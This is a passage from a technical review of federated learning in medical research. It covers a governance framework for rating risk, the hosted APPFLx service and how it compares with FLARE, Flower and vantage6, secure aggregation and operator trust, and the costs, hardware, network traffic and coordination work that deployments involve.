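*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (McWeeney, 2026) proposes a way for academic medical centres to decide how much protection a particular project requires. McWeeney works at Oregon Health & Science University, and two co-authors work for NVIDIA, whose FLARE software is the paper's example. The framework draws on a prototype network run by the US National Cancer Institute.

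An AI governance committee and the hospital's chief information security officer first rate the data and the model separately. Identifiable health records, genomic data and rare conditions count as high-risk data, while aggregated or synthetic data are low risk. A model is high risk if it is large and complex, such as a language model, or if it directly affects patient care. Simple models for research or administration are low risk. The two ratings determine the reviews:

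| Data risk | Model risk | Governance review | Security review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Suitability, performance across sites, bias, memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, limited access by role, and mandatory homomorphic encryption, differential privacy or both |
| High | Low | Memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, limited access by role |
| Low | High | Suitability, performance across sites, bias, resistance to attack | Limited access by role, with extra scrutiny of study leads and site administrators |
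| Low | Low | Expedited | Limited access by role |

For a high-risk project, the reviewers test the model and its training program before training begins, then run similar tests on the finished model. They also examine documents covering such things as the qualifications of people in sensitive roles, the access settings and the reasons for the chosen epsilon. McWeeney suggests choosing epsilon in a smaller trial on similar public data and taking the lowest value at which the model still works. If the model doesn't work at any acceptable value, the hospitals should reconsider whether the project needs sensitive data or federated learning.

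Two examples show how the ratings work. In the first, several centres train a model made of many small decision trees on de-identified clinical data, for research only. Both risks are low, so an expedited review is enough. If the centres add genomic data, the data risk may become high, and the reviewers must check whether the model memorises patient data and whether it resists attack. In the second example, the centres train a language model on health records and genomic data to support clinical decisions. Both risks are high, so the project needs the full set of reviews and protections.

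The framework also covers who may join. A US Justice Department programme restricts access to bulk sensitive data, including human genomic data, by "countries of concern" and by people who live in those countries or work for organisations there. In federated learning, records stay in the hospital, but McWeeney warns that a model may memorise them and that someone with access to the model could recover them by prompting it. Hospitals should therefore review the individuals in each role as well as the institutions that employ them.

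Custom code creates a conflict between partners. The site that developed the model wants to update its training program without waiting for administrators elsewhere, while those administrators may regard outside code as a threat to their systems. The developers also take a risk, because a compromised partner could copy or alter their confidential code. McWeeney offers no general solution but suggests that a consortium may do best with one central review led by its most experienced site. The other hospitals would then have to trust that site's judgement about risk, as well as whoever runs the aggregator.

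The framework is a guide for discussion, and nobody has validated it as a measuring instrument. Its main weakness is that it rates simple models as low risk. That makes sense for memorisation in a finished model, but a linear model's updates can be especially easy to turn back into patient records. A linear model trained on identifiable health records would fall into the second row of the table, which requires neither encryption nor added noise. The high-risk row also has a gap, because it lets hospitals use just one of the two. Encryption alone leaves the finished model unprotected, as McWeeney acknowledges, and noise added at the server leaves the individual updates readable there.

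## What a service platform takes over

After hospitals sign a contract, someone has to create the accounts, run the aggregator and start the training program at every site. The hospitals can do this work themselves with free software, or another organisation can do much of it for them.

NVIDIA FLARE, Flower and APPFL are software libraries, which the partners install and run on their own machines. Someone in the federation has to set up the server, issue credentials and install updates.

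Federated learning as a service is a hosted platform that handles identity, server set-up, job dispatch and monitoring for the sites. Researchers control it through a website, while each hospital still trains on its own computers. *Experiences Building Enterprise-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning to Power AI for Science* (Li, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a service in which each site registers its computer once and can then join many experiments.

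A managed consortium is an organisation whose staff recruit hospitals, negotiate agreements and help make the data comparable. It can use either a library or a service. Hospitals that sign up for a service on their own get working software, but no staff to reconcile their diagnosis codes or answer their ethics boards' questions.

### How APPFLx runs a federation

Argonne National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, built APPFLx as a hosted version of its APPFL library. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *APPFLx*, describe the design. A training run proceeds as follows:

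1. Each researcher signs in through Globus.
2. The leader of the federation creates a group in Globus and invites the other researchers.
3. Each site installs an endpoint, a program that accepts training tasks, on a computer that can read the patient records.
4. Each site uploads a data loader, a short script that tells the training program how to read that site's records.
5. The leader chooses the model, the number of rounds, the averaging method and the privacy settings on a web page.
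6. APPFLx starts a server in a container on Amazon's cloud.
7. The server sends the training task to every endpoint. Each site trains and places its weights in S3, Amazon's file storage. The server combines the weights and starts the next round.
8. APPFLx stores the logs and results, which all members of the group can read on the website.

Globus acts as a broker between the hospital and the platform. When a researcher signs in, her hospital checks her password and confirms her identity. Globus's *High Assurance Overview* states that Globus never sees the password. Hoang and colleagues write that most US universities and national laboratories have already connected their logins. They argue that signing in this way ties each site to a real researcher, whereas a certificate only shows that a named party owns a key.

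A researcher can also register with an ordinary email address that isn't linked to an institution. APPFLx's *Endpoint Installation* recommends an institutional account because collaborators can verify it more easily. If someone joins with a private address, the leader has to find another way to check who they are.

The endpoint belongs to Globus Compute, formerly called funcX, which runs Python functions on remote computers. In the 2023 design, each site had to allow outbound connections on two ports, which are numbered channels for network traffic. The endpoint used port 443 to fetch credentials and 5671 to exchange encrypted tasks and results. Globus' *Endpoint User Guide* now gives 443 as the default for tasks and results too. Secure websites normally use this port, so a hospital may not need to change its firewall unless it restricts which addresses its computers can contact.

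The server also connects outwards to Globus, so neither side has to accept a connection from the other. *Advances in APPFL* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with gRPC, a common messaging system that requires the server to accept incoming connections. The Utrecht and Heidelberg centres avoided incoming connections much as APPFLx does, by exchanging weights through an outside storage service.

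Globus Compute limits each task or result to 10 MB. The weights of ResNet18, the network used in the chest X-ray study, take up about 43 MB. APPFLx therefore sends instructions through Globus Compute and weights through S3.

According to APPFLx's *Start Experiments*, the leader can use a template model, upload a custom one or import one from GitHub. The leader also enters a privacy budget, and entering 0 turns privacy protection off. This is easy to misread if the budget is epsilon, because a value just above 0 would mean very strong protection.

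Only sites with a running endpoint take part. The leader can see each endpoint's status beforehand and email any hospital whose endpoint is off.

### What the demonstrations tested

Li and colleagues demonstrated the service in 2023 with five endpoints. Two were on the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, and the others were on Argonne's Polaris supercomputer, a Microsoft cloud machine and a MacBook. The researchers divided MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, into five equal parts and trained a small image network for ten rounds, with two passes through the local data in each round.

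The demonstration showed that one server could direct training on very different computers. It involved no patient data, hospital firewalls or ethics approvals. In the workflow that APPFL's developers published in 2025, a run like this is part of pre-deployment testing, when partners check their connections with a small public or artificial dataset before using real records.

Hoang and colleagues later used APPFLx with medical data in two studies. The first trained a model to estimate age from ECGs, with one site at Argonne and the other on a Google cloud machine run by the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts. The second trained a COVID-19 detector. Both of its endpoints were at the University of Chicago, although one used a public dataset collected from several hospitals, so the second study did not test whether two hospitals' IT departments would accept the same software.

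The server ran at the University of Illinois in both studies. APPFLx has an option to start a server automatically on Amazon's cloud. The studies provide evidence that Globus logins and endpoints work for medical research, but less evidence about the hosted server, the part that distinguishes the service from the library.

### The service and the library since 2023

APPFL (2024) added support for a new service website in version 1.1.0, released in December 2024. Later versions added tools for checking data before training and a tutorial for joining an international federation hosted by the APPFL team. The library has since reached version 1.12.0.

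The instructions for APPFLx are out of date. They still use the name funcX and specify Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security updates in 2024. The recommended version for the current library is Python 3.10. A hospital's IT department could reasonably refuse to install Python 3.8 alongside patient data, so the hospital should ask the developers for current instructions.

*Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL* (Li, Chunduru and colleagues, 2026) still describes APPFLx as the hosted way to join a federation, but it also proposes something like a successor that would use the American Science Cloud, a platform the Department of Energy is building to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and data. APPFL would provide the training and averaging methods, and the platform would provide logins, computing time, monitoring and storage.

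Part of this already exists as a prototype. At NERSC, a Department of Energy computing centre in California, authorised users can start an aggregation server from a notebook, a web page that runs code. Sites then connect to it for as long as the experiment lasts. This would help a group of hospitals where none can host a server.

Li and colleagues consider the platform's logins sufficient, but describe its support for running training jobs, monitoring them and storing successive versions of a model as partial. The project is mainly for national laboratories, universities and companies, although they mention protected information as one reason to use federated learning. A hospital would need to find out whether it could join and on what terms.

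### Whether the service provides secure aggregation

The server described in the 2023 APPFLx paper receives each site's model and combines the models itself, so it is a trusted aggregator. Globus logins and encrypted connections protect it. The paper says that institutions share their weights with APPFLx "to enable secure aggregation", although the server can see each site's model.

Differential privacy is the only protection in this design that limits what the server can learn, and it is optional. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested it on four medical tasks with three to six sites each: predicting death in breast cancer patients, detecting heart disease, outlining the brain in MRI scans and classifying skin lesions. Averaged over five runs per setting, performance fell as epsilon became smaller (which means stronger privacy), and the size of the drop varied by task.

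The description of the library changed in November 2025, when Li and colleagues wrote that it supported secure aggregation. Three months later, the release notes for version 1.9.0 listed secure aggregation as a new feature (APPFL, 2026). The developers may have had working code before the release. The notes do not specify whether the feature uses masks or encryption, how many sites can drop out, or whether it protects against a malicious server.

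In September 2026, Li and colleagues wrote that the library's secure aggregation "prevents the aggregator from inspecting individual contributions". This is the right property, but they do not describe the protocol that provides it. The library's package page still mentions only differential privacy as a privacy feature.

The service may also lack a feature that the library has. The instructions for starting an APPFLx experiment include no setting for secure aggregation. A hospital that needs secure aggregation should ask the operator which protocol the service runs, how many sites would have to collude to expose an update, and whether the files are masked before they reach S3.

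Some of the training methods that APPFLx offers do not work with masking. In asynchronous training, the server changes the shared model as soon as one site sends an update, so fast sites do not have to wait for slow ones. Masks cancel only when the server adds several sites' updates together, so a server that applies updates one at a time must receive each one unmasked.

Other sites may be able to read it too. Suppose the shared value of a weight is 0.3, and the server averages it equally with each new upload. Hospital 1 sends 0.2, so the new value is 0.25. Anyone who has both versions of the model can calculate

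$$2 \times 0.25 - 0.3 = 0.2$$

APPFLx also offers FedBuff, in which the server waits for updates from a small group of sites before updating the model. Masking could work with such a group, but the sites would have to know in advance which of them were in it. For ten hospitals with similar computers, it is simpler to wait for all ten.

### Which tasks a service removes

The main argument for a service is that it makes federated learning easier to adopt. Li and colleagues argued this in 2023, describing the existing frameworks as cumbersome because users had to download and configure complex software, set up trust between institutions by hand and understand how distributed training works. The argument holds for some of these tasks, as the table shows for APPFLx.

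| Task | What the service does | What the hospitals still do |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Uses Globus and each hospital's own login | Invite researchers and remove those who leave |
| Aggregation server | Starts and runs it | Assess the operator |
| Firewall | Needs no incoming connections | Allow outbound connections |
| Training jobs | Sends them to every site | Install, update and restart the endpoint |
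| Transfer of weights | Provides shared storage | Decide whether the weights may leave |
| Monitoring | Collects logs and results | Investigate faults on their own machines |
| Data preparation | Shows how each site's data are distributed | Clean the data, match the fields and write the loader |
| Ethics approval and contracts | Nothing | All of it |

The main benefit of a service platform is that no hospital has to accept connections from all the others. The partners also don't have to create and distribute certificates or keep a server running. For hospitals without engineers who know distributed computing, this could decide whether a project happens.

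Installing the endpoint still takes technical skill. The instructions require a Linux computer. Someone at the hospital creates a separate Python environment, downloads the APPFLx software, installs its packages, configures the endpoint and runs a small test. That person then sends the endpoint's identifier to the developers, who have someone at funcX add it to a Globus group by hand. The developers say they can't automate this step for safety reasons.

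If an ordinary user starts a Globus endpoint, it currently accepts tasks only from that user. A leader at another hospital would need either the owner's permission to submit tasks on the owner's behalf or an endpoint that serves several users. An administrator has to set up a multi-user endpoint and specify which Globus identity may use which local account, so a researcher may still need the IT department.

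Hospitals that train on a shared university cluster may also have to wait in a queue. Li and colleagues point out that the scheduling software on such machines is designed for a few long jobs, while federated learning needs many short ones. If a job waits 30 minutes on average, 40 rounds involve 20 hours of waiting, however fast the training is. Li and colleagues want computing centres to let partners reserve repeated slots or start a job whenever a new version of the model appears.

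Each hospital still has to write its own data loader because only the hospital knows how it stores its records. APPFLx's *Site Configuration* requires a function that returns the samples and their labels in the format of PyTorch, a common software package for neural networks. If one hospital's loader supplies blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre and another's in millimoles per litre, both can run without an error while the model trains on inconsistent numbers. The leader's chart of the data might reveal the difference if someone looks for it.

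A service platform makes monitoring only partly easier. Each site can see what happens on its own machines, and the training software records its own events. But Li and colleagues write that no single party can currently reconstruct the whole state of a run across several computing centres, including which site caused a failure. They developed a tool, HiveWatch, to collect this information, and say that partners' ability to diagnose a fault depends largely on having it.

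A platform cannot obtain ethics approval for a hospital. In *Federated machine learning for a facilitated implementation of Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, two institutions used the FeatureCloud platform to predict calcium deposits in the coronary arteries. After installing the software, the institutions obtained patients' consent before one of them created the project and invited the other.

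Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that setting up a site requires experience with Globus Compute and accounts on several platforms. They add that APPFLx depends heavily on Globus, which may make it hard to add many more sites, and that some organisations may only permit other login systems. They also call for a more complete investigation of the system's security.

These limits do not fit well with the same article's claim that APPFLx involves no trade-off and needs no more technical steps than other frameworks. The published studies do not compare set-up times or report a trial in which hospital staff unfamiliar with the software tried to install it. A service plausibly lowers the barrier of server administration, but most of the evidence comes from the people who built the service.

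A service can also create work. *Federated Learning for multi-omics*, a study of Parkinson's disease, used the open-source libraries NVIDIA FLARE and Flower. It rejected closed commercial platforms on the grounds that they can give outside parties control over data governance or require a security evaluation of the vendor, which can obstruct research. For a hospital that already has capable engineers, approving an outside operator could take longer than running a server.

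### What the operator can see and do

A hospital that uses APPFLx has to trust several organisations. The APPFLx team runs the website and can control the server, Amazon stores the weights and logs, and Globus confirms identities and relays tasks.

Unless the sites mask their weights, people with access to the server or the storage can read each hospital's model and could then attempt the reconstruction and membership attacks described earlier. The leader of a federation is a particular concern. APPFLx's *Create Federation* explains that the leader is also a site by default, so the person who controls the experiment may work at a hospital that treats some of the same patients as the other sites. The partners should ask whether the leader can open individual sites' weights as well as the combined results.

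The service also collects information other than the model weights. Before training, the leader can view a chart of how each site's data is distributed. The chart could reveal that hospital 1 has two patients with a rare diagnosis, no matter how well the aggregation protects the updates. During training, the leader can monitor each endpoint's use of processing power, memory and network capacity, and every member can read the logs and each site's validation accuracy.

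Even the data loader can contain sensitive details, such as folder names, the structure of a database or, if the programmer is careless, the database password. APPFLx runs the loader only on the site's computer, but the site first uploads the script to the APPFLx website. A safer loader reads the password from a protected file at the hospital.

The endpoint lets the service run programs where patient records are stored. A task can usually read any file that the local account running the endpoint can read. A program can open files outside the endpoint's starting folder, so following the instructions to choose that folder carefully does not limit what the program can read. Running the endpoint in a container, or under a separate account with access only to the study's records, gives better protection.

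The library's developers have reduced this risk. According to APPFL, since version 1.2.1 the server has sent only a "trigger function" through Globus Compute. This function presumably starts code already installed at the site, instead of delivering the whole training program. Globus' *Security Posture* describes a control that would work well with this change. An administrator can list the functions an endpoint may run. Globus rejects requests for any other function, and the endpoint checks the list again.

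The list controls only which function starts. If an approved function loads a model file that the leader uploaded, any code in that file also runs, so the hospital still has to review or isolate the file.

Hospitals must also install software from the operator. The package page for APPFL 1.12.0 lists fingerprints that a hospital can use to check that its copy matches the uploaded file. It has no provenance record, which would show where and how the developers built the package from the published code. A hospital with strict rules might build the package itself from source.

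Removing a researcher from a federation takes two steps, closing her hospital account and removing her from the federation's Globus group. In the gRPC version of APPFL, she logs in once and her computer stores renewable tokens. The server checks her group membership with each request, so her access ends when the leader removes her from the group. If her hospital closes her account but nobody updates the group, the stored tokens may continue to work. Globus lets administrators require a recent login, which would limit how long she keeps access.

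In the United States, a hospital may need a business associate agreement, a contract that HIPAA requires when an outside organisation handles patient information for it. Globus offers such an agreement with the University of Chicago, as described in *Managing Protected Data*. Globus' *High Assurance Eligible Services* lists logins, groups and Globus Compute among the services that may handle protected data under a suitable subscription, if users apply the required security settings. The agreement does not automatically cover the APPFLx server or its storage on Amazon's cloud. If a hospital's lawyers regard model updates as patient information, they will want agreements for the server and storage too.

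The hospital also depends on the operator to keep the service running. A research laboratory may lose funding for a platform or replace the platform. With a library, the partners could move the server to another machine and continue. Partners who use a service should therefore download a copy of the model after each important stage and make sure they could resume training without the service.

### How the main platforms differ

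The platforms differ most in who runs the server and how they protect the updates. The table describes vantage6 as the Personal Health Train uses it, since other federations can set it up differently. The security entries for NVIDIA FLARE and Flower come from their developers' own documentation.

| Platform | Who runs it | How it identifies sites | Protection during aggregation | Documented medical use |
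|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPFLx | The APPFLx team on Amazon's cloud, or the partners | Globus login and group membership | Optional noise; the library added secure aggregation in 2026, with no protocol named | Chest X-rays and ECGs |
| FeatureCloud | A public platform from European universities and companies, with software at each site | The project leader invites institutions | | Coronary calcium scores at two institutions |
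| vantage6, in the Personal Health Train | Medical Data Works, on Microsoft's cloud | Registration and a token for each round | Trusted aggregator on an isolated machine | Lung tumour outlines at 12 hospitals |
| NVIDIA FLARE | The partners | Certificates | Optional homomorphic encryption and noise | Parkinson's disease experiments |
| Flower | The partners | Registered public keys, if the operator requires them | Optional masking | Parkinson's disease experiments; basis of FLA3, installed at five institutions |

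Flower has the best-documented masking of these platforms. Its *Secure Aggregation Protocols* lists SecAgg, the 2017 protocol from Bonawitz and colleagues, and SecAgg+, in which each site shares masks with only some of the others. The partners can read the published security proofs and inspect the code, but they have to switch the protocol on in both the server's and the sites' programs and run the server themselves.

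Published comparisons of the platforms need some caution, because the platforms' developers often write them. In 2025, Li and colleagues compared eight libraries, including their own, APPFL. They gave APPFL full marks for privacy and security and Flower only partial marks, saying that Flower's protections are optional or come from outside software. APPFL's differential privacy is optional too, and Flower documents its masking protocols in more detail. The comparison is more persuasive where it counts against APPFL. Li and colleagues gave APPFL only partial marks for moving from simulation to real deployment, and noted that it lacks built-in support for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers.

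The type of model can determine which platform is suitable before security is considered. APPFLx takes models and data in PyTorch's format, which suits neural networks. *Federated learning frameworks* found that about 16 of 22 biomedical studies used neural networks, and that 12 of the 22 analysed images. The Parkinson's researchers had tables with few patients and considered deep networks less suitable for them. FLARE and Flower let them use simpler models from standard statistical software.

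## What a deployment costs

A hosted platform can run the server and send out training jobs, but each hospital still needs a computer, staff time and approvals. The costs of a federation fall into seven categories. Some arise once, some each time a hospital joins, and some with every study.

| Cost | Once for the federation | For each site | For each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Aggregation server | Training computer and storage | Extra capacity for a larger model |
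| Network traffic | Very little | Software downloads | Model transfers in every round |
| Staff time | Choosing and setting up the platform | Installation and connection tests | Supervising runs and fixing faults |
| Data preparation | Shared definitions | Link to the hospital's record systems | Selecting, cleaning and labelling records |
| Security and legal review | Model contract and rules | Site contract and security review | Ethics approval and review of new code |
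| Calendar delay | Agreeing on the rules | Waiting for the last site's approval | Waiting for the slowest computer and repeating failed runs |
| Maintenance | Server updates | Local updates and backups | Monitoring the model while it is in use |

A federation becomes cheaper per study as it runs more of them. Suppose that setting up takes 100 staff days centrally and 30 at each hospital, and that each study then takes 40 days centrally and 15 at each hospital. These numbers are invented, but they show the pattern. With $n$ hospitals and $m$ studies, the total in staff days is

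$$100 + 30n + m(40 + 15n)$$

Ten hospitals would spend 590 days on a single study. Five studies would take them 1,350 days, or 270 each.

*Real-world federated learning in radiology* (Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues, 2024) describes the German Radiological Cooperative Network (RACOON), which has a server at each of the country's 38 university hospitals. Later studies can use this network without building their own system.

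### Network traffic

Take a model with 25 million weights of four bytes each, about the size of a common image network. One copy is 100 MB. Each of ten hospitals downloads the model and uploads its changed weights in each of 40 rounds, so the total is

$$100\ \text{MB} \times 2 \times 10 \times 40 = 80{,}000\ \text{MB} = 80\ \text{GB}$$

Each hospital transfers 8 GB during training. Even at 30 megabits per second, a slow connection for an institution, the transfers take 36 minutes in total.

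Masking increases the size of uploads by up to about a quarter, and homomorphic encryption can make messages about 15 times larger. The table assumes that messages are encrypted in both directions and that a cloud company charges 10 cents per gigabyte.

| Protection | Total traffic | Transfer time for one hospital at 30 megabits per second | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 GB | 36 minutes | $8 |
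| Masking | 90 GB | 40 minutes | $9 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 1,200 GB | 8.9 hours | $120 |

Staff time costs far more than the encrypted traffic. At an assumed $400 a day, one engineer costs $2,000 a week, about 17 times as much. Schoenpflug, Bagan Benavides and colleagues (*Navigating real-world challenges*, 2025) needed several weeks just to find suitable hardware for a three-site federation and decide where to place it on the network.

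Traffic could become a serious problem for a large language model. With 7 billion four-byte weights, one copy is 28 GB, and the same 40 rounds would move 22.4 TB. Transfers would take about a week for a hospital with the slow connection, even without encryption. Hospitals can avoid most of this traffic by training and sending only a small set of added weights.

### Computers for training

*A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing* (Soltan, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) describes a deployment with very low hardware costs. Each of four hospital groups in the UK's National Health Service received a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that cost £45–85, with the software already installed. Three groups used data from 130,941 patients to train models that screen emergency patients for COVID-19 using vital signs and routine blood tests, and the fourth only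 tested the models.

A round took about 20 seconds for the simpler model and 30 seconds for the neural network, so the 150 rounds would take between 50 and 75 minutes. Such a cheap computer was enough because the models were tiny. The neural network had 27 inputs and one hidden layer of ten units, or about 300 weights. The 25-million-weight model in the traffic example is over 80,000 times as large.

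The price of the device is only part of the cost per site. The researchers rented a server on Microsoft's cloud, and hospital staff extracted the records, removed identifying details and loaded the data onto the device. Some sites had to change their firewall rules. According to the University of Oxford, the researchers did as much of the set-up as possible themselves before sending out the devices. All four hospital groups had also worked with the team on an earlier version of the test, so hospitals without that experience would probably need more time.

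Training on medical images requires much more expensive machines. Schoenpflug and colleagues trained on microscope images of melanoma, a skin cancer, at three sites. The company Roche used a data-centre machine with a 40 GB graphics processor (GPU), University Hospital Zurich used a workstation with a 12 GB GPU, and the third site used part of a university computing cluster.

Hospitals can also use good desktop hardware. In *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) placed identical computers at three German university hospitals, each with a GeForce RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU. Training a model to mark out breast cancer tissue took almost 14 hours, and a colorectal cancer model took 2.5 hours. One hospital's Wi-Fi connection sometimes slowed to 30 megabits per second.

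Babendererde and colleagues report that federated training was more efficient than training on pooled data. One pass through 12 colorectal cases took 69.6 seconds in the federation, where three computers worked in parallel, and 90.4 seconds with all the data in one place. The federation therefore used up to 209 seconds of machine time per pass, more than twice as much as the pooled run if that run used one computer.

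The hospitals did not have to change their firewalls, because messages passed through a relay server at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The study used only public images, so it also avoided most of the work of getting approval for patient records and preparing them.

### Runs that last for days

Each round of ordinary federated averaging lasts until the slowest site finishes training. If three hospitals take 10, 15 and 30 minutes to train, the round lasts 30 minutes, so together they reserve 90 minutes of machine time and use only 55. Buying a faster computer for the first hospital would not shorten the round.

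The melanoma study shows how long this can take. Its training and validation data came from just 56 cases, but each image was very large and the sites' computers differed in speed. Schoenpflug and colleagues trained one model to outline tumours and another to find a type of immune cell. They varied how many passes each site made through its data before reporting back. Both accuracy scores range from 0 to 1.

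| Local passes per round | Tumour outlines: days | Tumour outlines: accuracy | Immune cells: days | Immune cells: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 0.67 | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 25.2 | 0.75 | 5.7 | 0.71 |

Running 20 passes instead of five took twice as long for immune cells and brought no improvement, but for tumour outlines the extra two weeks raised accuracy from 0.67 to 0.75.

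The stopping rule probably explains some of the difference in time. Training ended after 20 rounds without improvement, which meant 20 extra passes at one pass per round but 400 at 20 passes per round. A federation that set this limit in passes instead of rounds might save several days.

Long runs also limit how often researchers can try something new. If a team discovers a wrong setting at the end of a 25-day run, it loses nearly a month. Five 25-day runs in a row take about four months, even if nothing fails.

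RACOON's first joint training involved six hospitals and 1,000 rounds. Bujotzek and colleagues report that runs broke down when sites went offline, when graphics drivers did not match and when hospitals made their nightly backups. While engineers repaired one site, computers at the others stood idle.

Even very reliable sites will interrupt a run of this length. If each hospital has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in any round, the chance that six hospitals complete 1,000 rounds without a failure is

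$$0.999^{6{,}000} \approx 0.25\%$$

RACOON saved copies of the model during training so that a failed run could resume from the last copy. Before restarting, researchers and local IT staff had to check that every site was ready.

### Installing the software and preparing the data

Before the first training round, the RACOON network had to sign a separate contract with each hospital, and further contracts allowed the platform's engineers to provide support there. The partners also had to decide whether a trained model counts as patient data. They decided that it does not, but other hospitals' lawyers might disagree.

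Some hospitals severely restricted internet access, so the engineers supplied a version of the platform that staff could install offline. Bujotzek and colleagues call this their most effective solution and long video calls their least effective. On those calls, engineers and hospital IT staff looked for faults together because the engineers could not connect to the hospital's server themselves. One fault could occupy people from the hospital, the federated learning platform and the company that supplied the image-labelling software.

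The federation trained a model to outline three kinds of abnormality in lung CT scans. Radiologists at three hospitals marked the abnormalities by hand, while those at the other three corrected outlines that an existing model had drawn. The two methods gave visibly different labels, which Bujotzek and colleagues attribute to an incomplete data specification. Writing a precise specification takes radiologists' time at the start, but relabelling hundreds of scans later would take much more. The team also used programs to check each site's files for missing labels and wrong dimensions.

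*Challenges in Implementing the Local Node Infrastructure* (Jacobs, Ehrengut et al., 2023) describes the work at one RACOON site, in Leipzig. Differences in data protection law slowed the agreement on data sharing. The hospital's server rack had room for only one GPU. RACOON distributed its software as virtual machines (complete computers simulated in software) in a format that Leipzig did not use. Converting them sometimes failed and delayed several updates.

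A hospital can put the training computer in its main IT department or run it separately in radiology. The IT department already has security controls, backups and links to the record systems, but it may restrict which hardware is used and who can administer it. A radiology department has more freedom, but must build and maintain everything itself. Jacobs and colleagues recommend using the IT department because this saves time.

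The department's daily backups are regarded as a major benefit, but they also interrupted RACOON's training runs. A hospital needs the backups, so the IT staff and the researchers have to agree on a schedule.

### The order of work

Ellrott and colleagues recommend starting with the parts that depend on other people. In condensed form, their order is:

1. Estimate whether joint training will improve the model enough to justify the effort.
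2. Bring in the IT, security and compliance teams at every site.
3. Assess the risks to privacy and fairness, and write the agreement between the sites.
4. Choose the first version of the platform and decide who pays for computing.
5. Connect two sites using public or artificial data, then try larger models.
6. Try to break the system's security and correct the weaknesses.
7. Fix the versions of the data and model, move to real records and check the results.

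Documentation should continue throughout, because a federation can lose a site if the only person who understands its system leaves.

Talks with IT and security teams can be the longest part of a deployment. A training platform may need exceptions to a hospital's security rules, and several teams have to accept the risk. Ethics boards and hospital lawyers may never have dealt with federated learning. Meanwhile, engineers can test the connection between two sites, as long as the test data contain no patient records.

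A project that needs approval from many hospitals usually waits longer than one that needs it from a single hospital, because training with all the partners can't start until the last one is ready. Suppose each hospital has a 90% chance of finishing its review within three months, independently of the others. The chance that all ten finish in time is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A federation can start with the hospitals that are ready and add others later, but the first rounds of training then lack patient data from the hospitals that join later.

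After that, the pace often depends on how long it takes to clean, format and check the data. Ellrott and colleagues also warn against spending too long on artificial data. Simple artificial records are enough to test connections, while realistic ones can take a lot of work to create.

Before they connect, the partners need to agree on who pays for computing. When a researcher at one hospital starts a training run, another hospital pays for the electricity or cloud machines the run uses at its site, so a badly configured job could cost that hospital a lot of money. The partners can limit computing use, allow each other equal use, or charge the researcher's institution.

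### Whether coordination takes most of the budget

In *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, Peltonen and Chomutare (2026) argue that most of the budget must go to coordination, governance and helping different professions understand each other. They base this on FederatedHealth, a project that ran from 2022 to 2025 with nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. The project aimed to train language models on clinical notes to find medical implants and harmful drug reactions.

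The article is a commentary drawn from experience and gives no budget or count of staff hours. Its statement that most of the budget "needs to be allocated" to these activities could be either advice for planning future projects or a description of what this one spent.

According to the commentary, configuring firewalls alone took weeks. The partners spent months on a common model and a code of conduct because the institutions wanted formal rules on risk and liability. Work that one engineer could do in a central system required several teams. In workshops held before the technical work began, people from different professions did not agree on what "data quality" meant.

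Other accounts support part of the argument. In the UK study, the computers cost less than a few hours of a specialist's time. Jacobs and colleagues also describe long negotiations. Kuo and colleagues heard that federated systems need a lot of engineering labour.

But several accounts give engineering and data preparation at least as much attention as coordination. Schoenpflug and colleagues found that the most time-consuming part of managing experiments was writing additions to NVIDIA FLARE, such as a way to stop training automatically. RACOON's guide for new federations has 29 steps, of which 12 concern organisation or law and 17 concern computers, data and experiments. A step can take an hour or several months, so the count does not measure cost, but it shows how much technical work remains after the contracts are signed.

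The result also depends on how a project classifies its hours. If two engineers and a security officer spend a day opening a firewall, an accountant could record the day as engineering, coordination or security review. FederatedHealth also needed an unusual amount of coordination because it involved five countries' interpretations of data protection law and notes in several languages.

Good evidence shows that staff time usually costs more than network traffic or a modest training computer, but it does not establish that coordination alone takes more than half the budget. The commentary still gives a hospital group a practical reason to put coordination on its own budget line, with named people and paid hours, instead of expecting researchers to do it in their spare time.

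Peltonen and Chomutare suggest reducing the burden on smaller institutions by letting partners contribute at different levels. Full partners would have the people, computers and data for every task. Others could contribute a dataset or particular expertise, with help from the full partners. This would make joining cheaper for a small hospital, but the larger partners would need funding for the support they provide.

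### Published budgets

The best-known large budget is that of MELLODDY, a three-year project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained models together to predict how chemical compounds behave. Johnson & Johnson gives the project's estimated budget as €18.4 million for 17 partners, or about €6.1 million a year. That is about €1.1 million per partner over the whole project.

Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019) reported at the start of the project that the ten companies were providing more than half of the planned funding and the European Union the rest. When the project ended, Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022) said it had received €18 million. The amount received is not necessarily the cost, since partners may spend less than their grants or use staff whose time is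 not counted in the total.

Hospitals cannot simply scale the figure to their own number of sites. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* describes how MELLODDY developed a new platform, whereas a hospital group can now begin with free software. The project also used measurements of chemicals, so it did not need hospitals to approve the use of patient records. But its partners were direct competitors with valuable secrets, which probably raised the cost of security.

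Technology companies support the Cancer AI Alliance. Donated money and technical help can reduce what the cancer centres spend, but a federation without such partners would have to pay for the same work. The total raised would therefore be a poor guide to the cost of each model. To work out that cost, hospitals would need records of staff days, computing and outside contracts, divided between building the platform and running each study.

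### Maintenance

A research team can switch everything off after a study, but a permanent network has to keep paying for maintenance. In the UK COVID-19 project, hospitals removed and destroyed the memory cards from their devices, which protected the data and ended the maintenance.

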